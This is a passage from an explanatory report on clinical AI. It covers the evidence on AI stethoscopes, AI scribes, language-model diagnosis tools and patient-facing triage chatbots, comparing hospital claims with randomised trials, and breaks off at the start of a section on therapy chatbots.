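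Medcalf and Eko Health both describe the favourable results as those obtained when doctors used the device "as intended". But the protocol left its use to each clinician's discretion, so a GP who rarely used it was still following the protocol. The researchers had warned in the protocol that setting no requirement might limit sustained use. The intention-to-treat analysis tested what an NHS body would get if it bought the stethoscopes and provided the same training. A version linked to patients' records, or one reserved for high-risk patients, as Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation suggests in Hinze's article, might do better, but TRICORDER did not test either.

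The researchers had designed the trial to support recommendations on buying the device across the NHS. By August 2025, before publishing the full results, they were planning to extend the device's use to practices in Wales, south London and Sussex. Eko Health said in January 2026 that the findings had "informed expanded use" in those areas, but did not say how many practices were involved or whether the device now connects to their records.

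## AI scribes that write clinical notes

Most practices in the TRICORDER trial gave up the AI stethoscope within a year, partly because it added steps to a consultation. AI scribes remove a step by listening to the consultation and drafting the note that the clinician would otherwise type. Hospitals have adopted them more widely than any other kind of clinical AI. In randomised trials, clinicians with a scribe felt less exhausted by their work, but they saved far less time than some hospitals had announced. Researchers have not yet tested whether scribes improve patients' health.

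### How a scribe works

The clinician asks the patient's permission and starts an app, usually on a phone. The app records the conversation, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A large language model (LLM) then drafts a note that sorts the conversation into symptoms, findings, diagnosis and plan. The clinician corrects the draft, adds anything missing and signs it into the patient's record. Some scribes also suggest billing codes. Patients seldom object. In a trial at the University of Wisconsin, 22 refused, fewer than one in a thousand.

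The older alternatives to AI scribes leave doctors more work or cost more. Dictation software types out what a doctor says after the visit, so the doctor still has to compose the note. Human scribes write the note, but they are expensive and hard to recruit.

### Adoption

Clinicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on notes for every eight hours of patient care (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*). Some of this work happens in the evening, and studies link it to burnout. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians, 31% of whom spent more than six hours a week on notes after hours.

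By the end of 2025, 63% of hospitals using Epic's records system had adopted AI scribes, according to Stanford HAI. Abridge, one of the main vendors, expanded from about 100 health systems to more than 150, including Kaiser Permanente, which has 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Epic also offer scribes, according to Healthcare Dive. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that physicians have adopted scribes faster than almost any earlier technology.

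These figures are counts of organisations, and many clinicians within them have no scribe or rarely use one. Rotenstein and colleagues studied five American academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Only 1,809 of the 8,581 clinicians in their sample had access to one. Of the 1,357 whose use the researchers could measure, 577 used the scribe for at least half of their visits.

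Scribes were easier to adopt than a sepsis alert or an AI stethoscope because they take over a job clinicians dislike, within the records system clinicians already use. The clinician also reads each draft before signing it, which gives hospitals some protection against errors. Doctors notice the benefit on the first day, whereas ward staff can't notice a slightly lower death rate. Scribes can also bring in money through extra visits and higher bills.

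### What hospitals announced

Stanford HAI's summary for 2025 states that physicians in several hospital systems spent "up to 83% less time writing notes". The figure comes from Sharp HealthCare in California, which reported an 83% reduction in note-writing effort, not time. A doctor may find editing a draft much less tiring than typing a note and still take nearly as long.

According to the same summary, Northwestern Medicine in Illinois reported a 112% return on investment after introducing Microsoft's DAX Copilot. Physicians there who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saw 11.3 more patients a month and spent 24% less time on documentation. The last two figures are for frequent users, who may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

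Scribes also saved a lot of time in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians spent 36.3% of a simulated consultation on notes without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%. In real practices, by contrast, clinicians use the scribe for only some visits and need accurate notes for patients they will see again.

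Early surveys of burnout were encouraging but weak. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, without a comparison group, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. In other pilots, most users did not answer the surveys. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, about 30% of 873 users responded after 42 days and 22% after 84 days, and at Emory in Atlanta 11% of 557 users responded, according to Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025). Clinicians who disliked the software and stopped using it had little reason to reply, so the answers may come mostly from satisfied users.

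### The randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes for two months from November 2024.

The Wisconsin trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), tested the scribe Abridge in a 24-week stepped-wedge study. The 66 clinicians, mostly physicians, were randomly assigned to start using it in week 1, 7 or 13. The hospital and a public research grant funded the trial, and Abridge gave no funding.

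The table shows the change compared with no scribe, with 95% confidence intervals. Each exhaustion scale covers four points, and a fall is an improvement.

| | Time on notes | Work exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| UCLA, Nabla | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | −0.36 hours a day (−0.55 to −0.17) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

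In the Los Angeles trial, only Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by a statistically significant amount. The confidence intervals for the two products overlap widely, so the trial does not show that Nabla is better than DAX Copilot. Physicians used DAX Copilot in 34% of their visits and Nabla in 30%, which limited how much time either could save.

DAX Copilot users saved almost no time, yet they reported at least as much relief as Nabla users. Their score on a task-load scale from 0 to 400 fell by 39.9 points, compared with 31.7 for Nabla users. Perhaps checking a draft is less tiring than writing one, even if it takes as long. But the physicians also knew they had a scribe, which is unavoidable in such trials, and those who expected it to help may have answered the questionnaires more favourably. The UCLA researchers had planned the burnout scores as secondary measures and want larger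 trials to confirm the results.

Well-being was the main outcome in Wisconsin, and 99.7% of the surveys came back, which removes the main weakness of the earlier pilots. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and the improvement lasted for the whole trial. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but this result was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.04, and the researchers had set a limit of 0.025 by splitting the usual 5% threshold between their two main outcomes. Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, concludes that scribes reduce exhaustion but do much less for the positive side of work.

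Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that Wisconsin clinicians using AI scribes spent about 21 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day and 30 minutes less on work outside working hours. The saving outside working hours shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, which they attributed to the way they had converted the data to a standard day. The trial admitted only clinicians who were willing to use a scribe, so its results may not apply to others.

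A smaller trial at the hospital group Providence had more striking results. TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements* reports that researchers picked 24 family clinicians from more than 100 who were struggling with their notes, and randomly assigned some of them to use DAX Copilot. Those with the scribe spent 29 fewer minutes a day on after-hours notes, and their burnout scores fell by 30%. Clinicians who struggle with their notes have the most to gain from a scribe, and in a trial this small, one or two unusual participants can change the average.

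*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies of scribes, two of them randomised. Its pooled estimate is a small saving in documentation time, but the interval runs from a large saving to a moderate increase. For burnout, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall includes zero benefit. So a hospital cannot count on repeating Wisconsin's result.

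### Larger studies and self-selection

Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes in working time between clinicians who got an AI scribe and clinicians without one. Before adjustment, adopters' time on notes fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight scheduled hours with patients, while the other clinicians' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours, so the two changes differed by about 13 minutes. After adjustment for each clinician's usual pace, the month and the number of visits, the estimated difference was 16 minutes.

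| Change with a scribe | All adopters (95% interval) | Used in at least half of visits | Other adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on notes | −16.0 (−18.3 to −13.7) | −27.3 | −9.8 |
| Minutes on all work in the record | −13.4 (−17.7 to −9.1) | −21.3 | −9.1 |
| Minutes on the record after hours | −3.1 (−6.8 to +0.5) | −5.5 | −1.9 |
| Visits per week | +0.49 (+0.17 to +0.81) | +1.02 | +0.20 |

The minutes are per eight scheduled hours. Adopters spent about 10% less time on notes and 3% less total time in the electronic health record.

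Frequent users saved almost three times as much time on notes as the other adopters. Mass General Brigham, one of the study's institutions, put this finding in the subheading of its announcement, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. The comparison partly measures whom the scribe suits, so it does not show that every clinician would save 27 minutes by using it more. Clinicians who found that the software suited their patients and their style presumably kept using it, while those who had to rewrite every draft gave up. Frequent users had also spent longer on notes to begin with (2.85 hours, against 2.61 for the other adopters), so they had more time to save.

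Self-selection also affects the 16-minute figure, because clinicians at four of the five institutions had chosen to have a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone who received access, including those who hardly used it, so their estimate is more cautious than one based on active users. The two groups had also followed similar trends before adoption. But some clinicians may have asked for a scribe during an unusually bad period and would have recovered somewhat without one. The study's most reliable data end five months after adoption, so it is unclear whether the savings grow with practice or fade.

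Smaller studies found savings of similar size. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed doctors at work and measured a saving of 42.7 seconds per consultation, or about 18 minutes for a doctor who sees 25 patients a day. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, although most participants believed they were saving hours of after-hours work each week. That study found no significant change in burnout.

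### Errors and omissions

In the UCLA trial, physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. The researchers recorded one mild adverse event. The trial did not count errors note by note, so it is unclear whether they were rare enough to be tolerable.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Affairs health system in Seattle compared notes written by AI and by people for the same cases (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2026, as reported by the blog Awesome Capital, 2026). Raters scored each note on ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, for a total of up to 50 points. The gap was widest for a conversation about back pain with loud background noise, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. People also did significantly better in two other cases, one of them about chest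 pain. The researchers called for independent evaluations of note quality before large-scale deployment (MDLinx, *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter*, 2026), although most Epic hospitals already had AI scribes by then.

Wisconsin's quality scores look much better, averaging 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness on a sample of 7,966 notes. However, an LLM did the scoring by checking each note against the transcript of the visit. This method catches invented statements and major omissions but not speech recognition errors, which probably caused the problems in Reddy's noisy case. If the software misheard a drug's name, the transcript would contain the same mistake and the note would still look accurate.

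Clinicians may find omissions harder to catch than false statements, because they have to remember what is missing from the draft. In the general practice study, notes made with the scribe contained more examination findings and plans but fewer symptoms. They often missed non-verbal cues, and doctors had to review every note. The notes were also longer, so the next doctor to see the patient has more to read. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) also reports longer notes.

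Whoever signs a note is responsible for it, and Shryock warns that lawyers and auditors are starting to read AI-drafted notes closely. The Texas attorney general has already challenged one company over the error rates it claimed for its clinical documentation software. Vendors can also update a scribe without telling the hospital, so a scribe that was accurate may not stay accurate. Afshar and Baumann's team therefore checks its data for sudden changes every two weeks.

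### What happens to the saved time

In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, time on notes fell by 16 minutes, but total time in the health record fell by only 13. After-hours work changed little, and that change could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time checking drafts, answering patients' messages and reviewing test results, though they did not measure this. Such work may benefit patients more than typing notes does.

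Clinicians also saw slightly more patients, with an increase of 0.49 visits a week, or about two a month. Frequent users gained four or five a month, well below the 11.3 that Northwestern reported. Neither the five institutions nor Providence required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients, but Providence's clinicians saw 1.7 more a day, which the researchers attributed to smoother work and a smaller backlog.

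In general practice, the scribe did not shorten consultations, and neither doctors nor patients thought it improved communication. By contrast, *With ambient AI, 93% of doctors can give patients "full attention"* (Berg, 2025) reports gains in attention from a pilot at Sutter Health in California, where clinicians rated themselves.

### Billing and the cost to payers

American insurers pay for an outpatient visit according to its level, from 1 to 5. The level depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took, and the note has to justify the level. A fuller note can support a higher level. A scribe can also suggest codes that the doctor would have left out, and can free time for more visits. An increase in the average level or number of codes is called higher coding intensity.

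Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that each adopter brought in an extra $167 a month (95% confidence interval $87 to $248) at Medicare's rates, or about $2,000 a year. A study at the University of California, San Francisco, put the gain at roughly $3,000 a year, according to Advisory Board (2026). *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products. The institute concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising health costs, and cited one health system that gained $1,004 a month per clinician. Insurers, employers and patients pay for any such income that a hospital counts towards its return on investment.

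Billing records show that the share of visits billed at higher levels has risen, but they do not isolate the effect of scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that had adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. But hospitals bought most of their scribes near the end of that period, and new rules changed how doctors choose the billing level in 2021. The study also had no comparison group, and in American doctors' offices generally, the share of visits billed under the level 4 code for established patients rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

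A larger estimate comes from an analysis for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, which linked AI coding tools to $663 million in extra inpatient spending over three years, and more aggressive coding to at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending, according to OPEN MINDS's *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*. The inpatient figure covers plans with about 62 million members, or roughly $11 per member over the three years. The analysis concerns AI billing software in general, and insurers benefit from a high figure when they negotiate prices with hospitals.

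Hospitals reply that the bills have become more accurate. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) quotes a provider-side expert making this argument, and Trilliant Health also considers fraud an unlikely explanation, because doctors may previously have undercharged. Wisconsin's data offer some support. In a comparison of 6,110 notes that used professional coders as the reference, AI-drafted notes matched the billed diagnoses better than the others did (6.87 versus 5.94 out of 10). The comparison did not test whether the level of the visit was right, and payers' costs rise whether or not the bills are more accurate.

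Insurers can accept the higher bills, downgrade expensive visits or cut the rates they pay. In April 2026 Caroline Pearson, head of the Peterson institute, said insurers and providers agreed that coding intensity had risen, but that good data for 2025 were still lacking, according to Axios. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health have announced a nationwide study of scribes and health spending.

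### Is a gain for clinicians enough?

None of the trials or large studies of scribes measured a patient outcome such as death, complications or symptoms. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) notes that Rotenstein and colleagues did not assess the quality of the notes either. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the researchers call for longer studies of the quality, cost and experience of care. UCLA has since completed a trial of how scribes affect patients' experience of outpatient visits, listed in ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026). Wisconsin's researchers interviewed 20 of the 856 patients they had invited, and those interviewed described their clinicians as more attentive.

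Supporters think a better working life for clinicians justifies scribes without any such evidence, just as hospitals hire secretaries without a mortality trial. The doctor in WCBE's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) is one of many who like their AI notetaker. After the Wisconsin trial, researchers interviewed ten participants, and nearly all said they would have been disappointed or considered leaving if the hospital had removed the software. Scott Smitherman, a medical informatics chief at Providence, says some doctors who had thought of quitting medicine now plan to work a few more years.

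Hossein Estiri, a medical AI researcher, argues instead in a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine that hospitals that invest only in tools like scribes help their staff without advancing their clinical mission. Estiri accepts that scribes save about 20 minutes a day and reduce burnout, which he calls "real value with real evidence", but describes a scribe as "fundamentally the automation of a clerical task". Money and staff time spent on scribes are no longer available for tools that might improve patients' health, a wider problem in how hospitals choose what to buy. Reporting can obscure the difference between helping staff and improving patients' health. Stanford HAI, for example, describes scribes as the most widely adopted "clinical AI", but the outcomes it lists are time, workload, visits and revenue.

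Supporters and critics of AI scribes agree on most of the facts but disagree about what a hospital may count as success. The case for scribes is strongest when the hospital's own savings cover their cost. After its trial, the University of Wisconsin's health system extended the scribe to 556 clinicians and cut the number using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. The case is weaker when higher bills cover the cost, because patients and employers then pay for a tool that has so far been shown to benefit only clinicians. In an interview with NIHCM, the health economist Hannah Neprash suggests that scribes might still save money overall if fewer clinicians left their jobs, but neither the UCLA trial nor the Wisconsin trial ran long enough to test this.

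## Chatbots and language models for diagnosis and medical advice

The language models that draft notes for AI scribes can also suggest diagnoses and answer patients' questions. Recent models score higher than doctors on written cases. The gains were usually smaller, and sometimes absent, when researchers gave the models to clinicians or patients and measured what those people did. Companies were comparing chatbots with doctors before the current models existed, and critics' objections to those comparisons also apply to many of today's studies.

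### Babylon Health

In June 2018 the British company Babylon Health presented test results at London's Royal College of Physicians and announced that its AI gave health advice "on-par with practicing clinicians", according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors in global healthcare first* (2018). The system asked about symptoms and calculated the probability of different illnesses, but it was not a language model.

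Babylon's system scored 81% on questions like those in the final examination for trainee GPs, which had an average pass mark of 72% (Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018)). But a pass mark is the lowest acceptable score, so beating it does not show that the system matched a typical doctor. The Royal College of General Practitioners does not publish past papers, so Babylon used publicly available example questions (MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*). In a second test, four GPs acted out 100 vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients) written by Babylon. The system was 80% accurate, and the seven doctors it was compared with ranged from 64% to 94%.

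Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics in Sydney, criticised the design within days. His objections in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018) included the use of artificial patients. He and two colleagues then wrote to *The Lancet* that doctors, not lay users, had entered the data. A doctor playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and what to call them. The letter also warned that the service might perform "significantly worse" than doctors, according to Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’*. Meanwhile, another doctor, posting as Dr Murphy, published videos in which the chatbot reached questionable conclusions about chest pain and other complaints. Most people who responded worried that the NHS was already using the tool with patients, MobiHealthNews reported.

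By then, Londoners could register with GP at Hand, an NHS practice that offered video consultations through Babylon's app. The company also ran a service in Rwanda, expanded in the United States and listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021, valued at about $4 billion. In 2023 it ran out of money. Its American business went bankrupt, and administrators sold the British one for a tiny fraction of the company's former value. Babylon had been losing a lot of money on its medical services as a whole, so its collapse is weak evidence of how good the chatbot's advice was.

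### Language models against doctors

Language models now get almost perfect scores on medical licensing examinations, as Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. An examination question has one correct answer and contains the facts needed to reach it, whereas in a consultation someone has to find those facts first.

Microsoft also tried to test that step. In June 2025 it announced that its system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 practising doctors averaged about 20%. The system and the doctors began with a short description and had to ask questions and order tests. This is closer to medical practice than an examination, but the doctors could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, and they were generalists, who would normally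 refer such patients to a specialist. The journal also picks unusual cases, and every patient in them has a real and often rare disease. The comparison therefore shows that the system can solve difficult cases better than an unaided generalist, but not how often it would send a patient with a simple headache for needless tests.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of doctors in six experiments. Five used written cases, and most of the doctors' scores came from earlier studies. The table gives median scores from two of those five.

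| | Diagnosis (six cases) | Treatment decisions (five cases) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Doctors with their usual resources | 74% | 34% |

The gap in treatment decisions is very large and statistically significant. In diagnosis, o1-preview's lead over the doctors could be due to chance, because there were only six cases. The model also was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that doctors must not miss.

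The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and unaided doctors on treatment decisions cannot be confidently attributed to better reasoning. Giving a point for each relevant item rewards long answers, and a model can list far more items than a doctor would bother to write.

The sixth experiment avoided some of these problems by using 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. At three moments in each patient's care, the model and two senior doctors suggested diagnoses based on the text in the record at that point. Two other doctors rated the suggestions without knowing who had made them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often the suggestions included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

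| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model was right in 51 cases and the better of the two doctors in 42. By admission, the model's lead had shrunk to two cases. Its advantage was largest when the least information was available, which is also when a second opinion could make the most difference. However, the comparison included only two doctors, and the raters gave the same score only 54% of the time.

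Both the model and the doctors worked only from text. They could not see whether a patient was pale or in distress, and nobody acted on their suggestions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions" (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*). Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide who needs treatment first and where to send them, and these decisions often do not depend on the exact diagnosis. They conclude that the results justify trials with patients. Their 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the title no longer included "superhuman" when *Science* published the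 paper.

### Doctors using a language model

The figures for doctors with GPT-4 come from two randomised trials. In the 2024 trial of diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the 25 doctors who had access to it, and that access barely improved their scores. In the trial of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, and seven points better than doctors without it.

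A model helps a doctor only when the doctor recognises that it is right and changes a decision. A doctor who changes decisions too readily will also adopt the model's mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects.

All these studies used written cases. The largest tests with real patients took place in and around Nairobi, Kenya, at clinics run by the company Penda Health. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The software, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check what the clinician types into the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice and red if the clinician should review the decision. Clinicians do not have to ask it anything, which removes the extra step that put many British GPs off the AI stethoscope.

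The first study, Korom and colleagues (2025), *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the software. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which had an interest in a good result. The reviewers also judged care from the notes, and the software prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent errors in the comparison group may have been steps that clinicians took but did not record.

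*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested nearly the same software in a randomised trial with a patient outcome. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the software, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

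| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw percentages slightly favour the other group. The adjusted and raw results probably differ because the two groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

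Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated the notes, recorded diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, announced the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But correct use of antibiotics for fever and new diagnoses of high blood pressure and child malnutrition, which depended less on how well clinicians wrote, were about the same in both groups. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 patients in the one for antibiotics, so the trial could have missed real improvements. It remains unclear how much of the improvement in ratings came from better care and how much from better notes.

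The researchers also examined 1,000 red alerts. Experts considered the software's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision about how far to follow it was unjustified. The officers ignored or only partly followed much sound advice, as the American doctors had with GPT-4.

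Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to the software, but they note that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. That saving leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so its care may have had less room to improve than care at a poorer public clinic.

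A trial in eye care found a much larger effect on accuracy. *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*, by Wu, Qian and colleagues, tested EyeFM, which combines a language model with software for reading eye images. Its developers trained it on 14.5 million images of the retina (Ohio State University's *Clinical trial shows “eye care copilot” can improve retinal disease diagnoses*). Ophthalmologists with EyeFM diagnosed 92.2% of patients correctly, compared with 75.4% for those without it. The ophthalmologists with EyeFM also wrote their reports about a minute faster (AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*).

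EyeFM may have helped more than GPT-4 did because it reads the image itself, so its advice does not depend on what a doctor chooses to type in. Its task was also narrower than general medicine. But the trial ran at a single centre, and diagnostic accuracy is a surrogate outcome, because patients benefit only if they then get a treatment that preserves their sight.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

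Bean and colleagues tested the weakness that critics had seen in Babylon's trials. They recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, which described symptoms as if the participant had them at home. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Doctors had agreed on the best answers beforehand.

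When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used one.

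The transcripts show where the information was lost.

| A relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred when participants described the case. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details, and participants added more later in only seven of those. The second loss came at the end, when many participants did not choose the right condition even though the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct, so participants had to choose between them without medical knowledge.

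The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people and their results varied much less. Developers who test a chatbot only on simulated patients will therefore probably overestimate how well it works with real people.

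The participants were not ill and received £2.25 for taking part. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone copying from a scenario, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which an NHS web page is already a good source of advice. A chatbot could be more useful to someone with a rare disease, but the study did not test that.

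Tools that ask the questions themselves may avoid part of the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, describes a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced people's uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Chatbots can also help patients prepare for a consultation. In another study, patients who received a plain-language AI summary before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better conversations with the doctor (Cheng (2026), *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*).

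### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each with 16 variants that differed in details such as the patient's race and sex. In 52% of emergencies, the chatbot advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Some of these patients had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and others were close to respiratory failure.

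The 52% figure is based on only four of the 60 vignettes, the unambiguous emergencies, of which two were about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. The chatbot under-triaged in 33 of its 64 answers to variants of these four. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, also object to how the researchers asked the questions. The chatbot had to reply with one of four letters, using only the information in the message and without asking any questions. Fraile Navarro's team ran the 60 vignettes, without their variants, through six other recent models and changed the format.

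| Format | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Question in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Question in a patient's words, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

The researchers had expected free conversation to help, as it had in their earlier experiment with different scenarios. Here it made the measured result worse. Every under-triaged free answer told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". In 60% of the free answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient was asked to check, but the test ended after one message, leaving no chance to follow up.

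Coiera, who had criticised Babylon's tests as too easy on a chatbot, now argues with other researchers that a test can also be too harsh. They have good evidence that the 52% figure is unstable. But they could not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, so their evidence does not show that it is safe. A same-day appointment is also not good enough for someone with a severe asthma attack.

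Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that OpenEvidence, a product for doctors, leaned towards caution in a similar test. Caution protects patients in an emergency but could fill emergency departments with people who do not need to be there. A chatbot's stated confidence is not much help in spotting its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency.

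### Therapy chatbots

Trials of mental health chatbots measure a patient outcome directly, because patients report their symptoms in questionnaires. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, in-person group therapy, or a waiting list. The programme lasted 12 weeks, with a follow-up three months later. Students responded better to the chatbot than to group therapy, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

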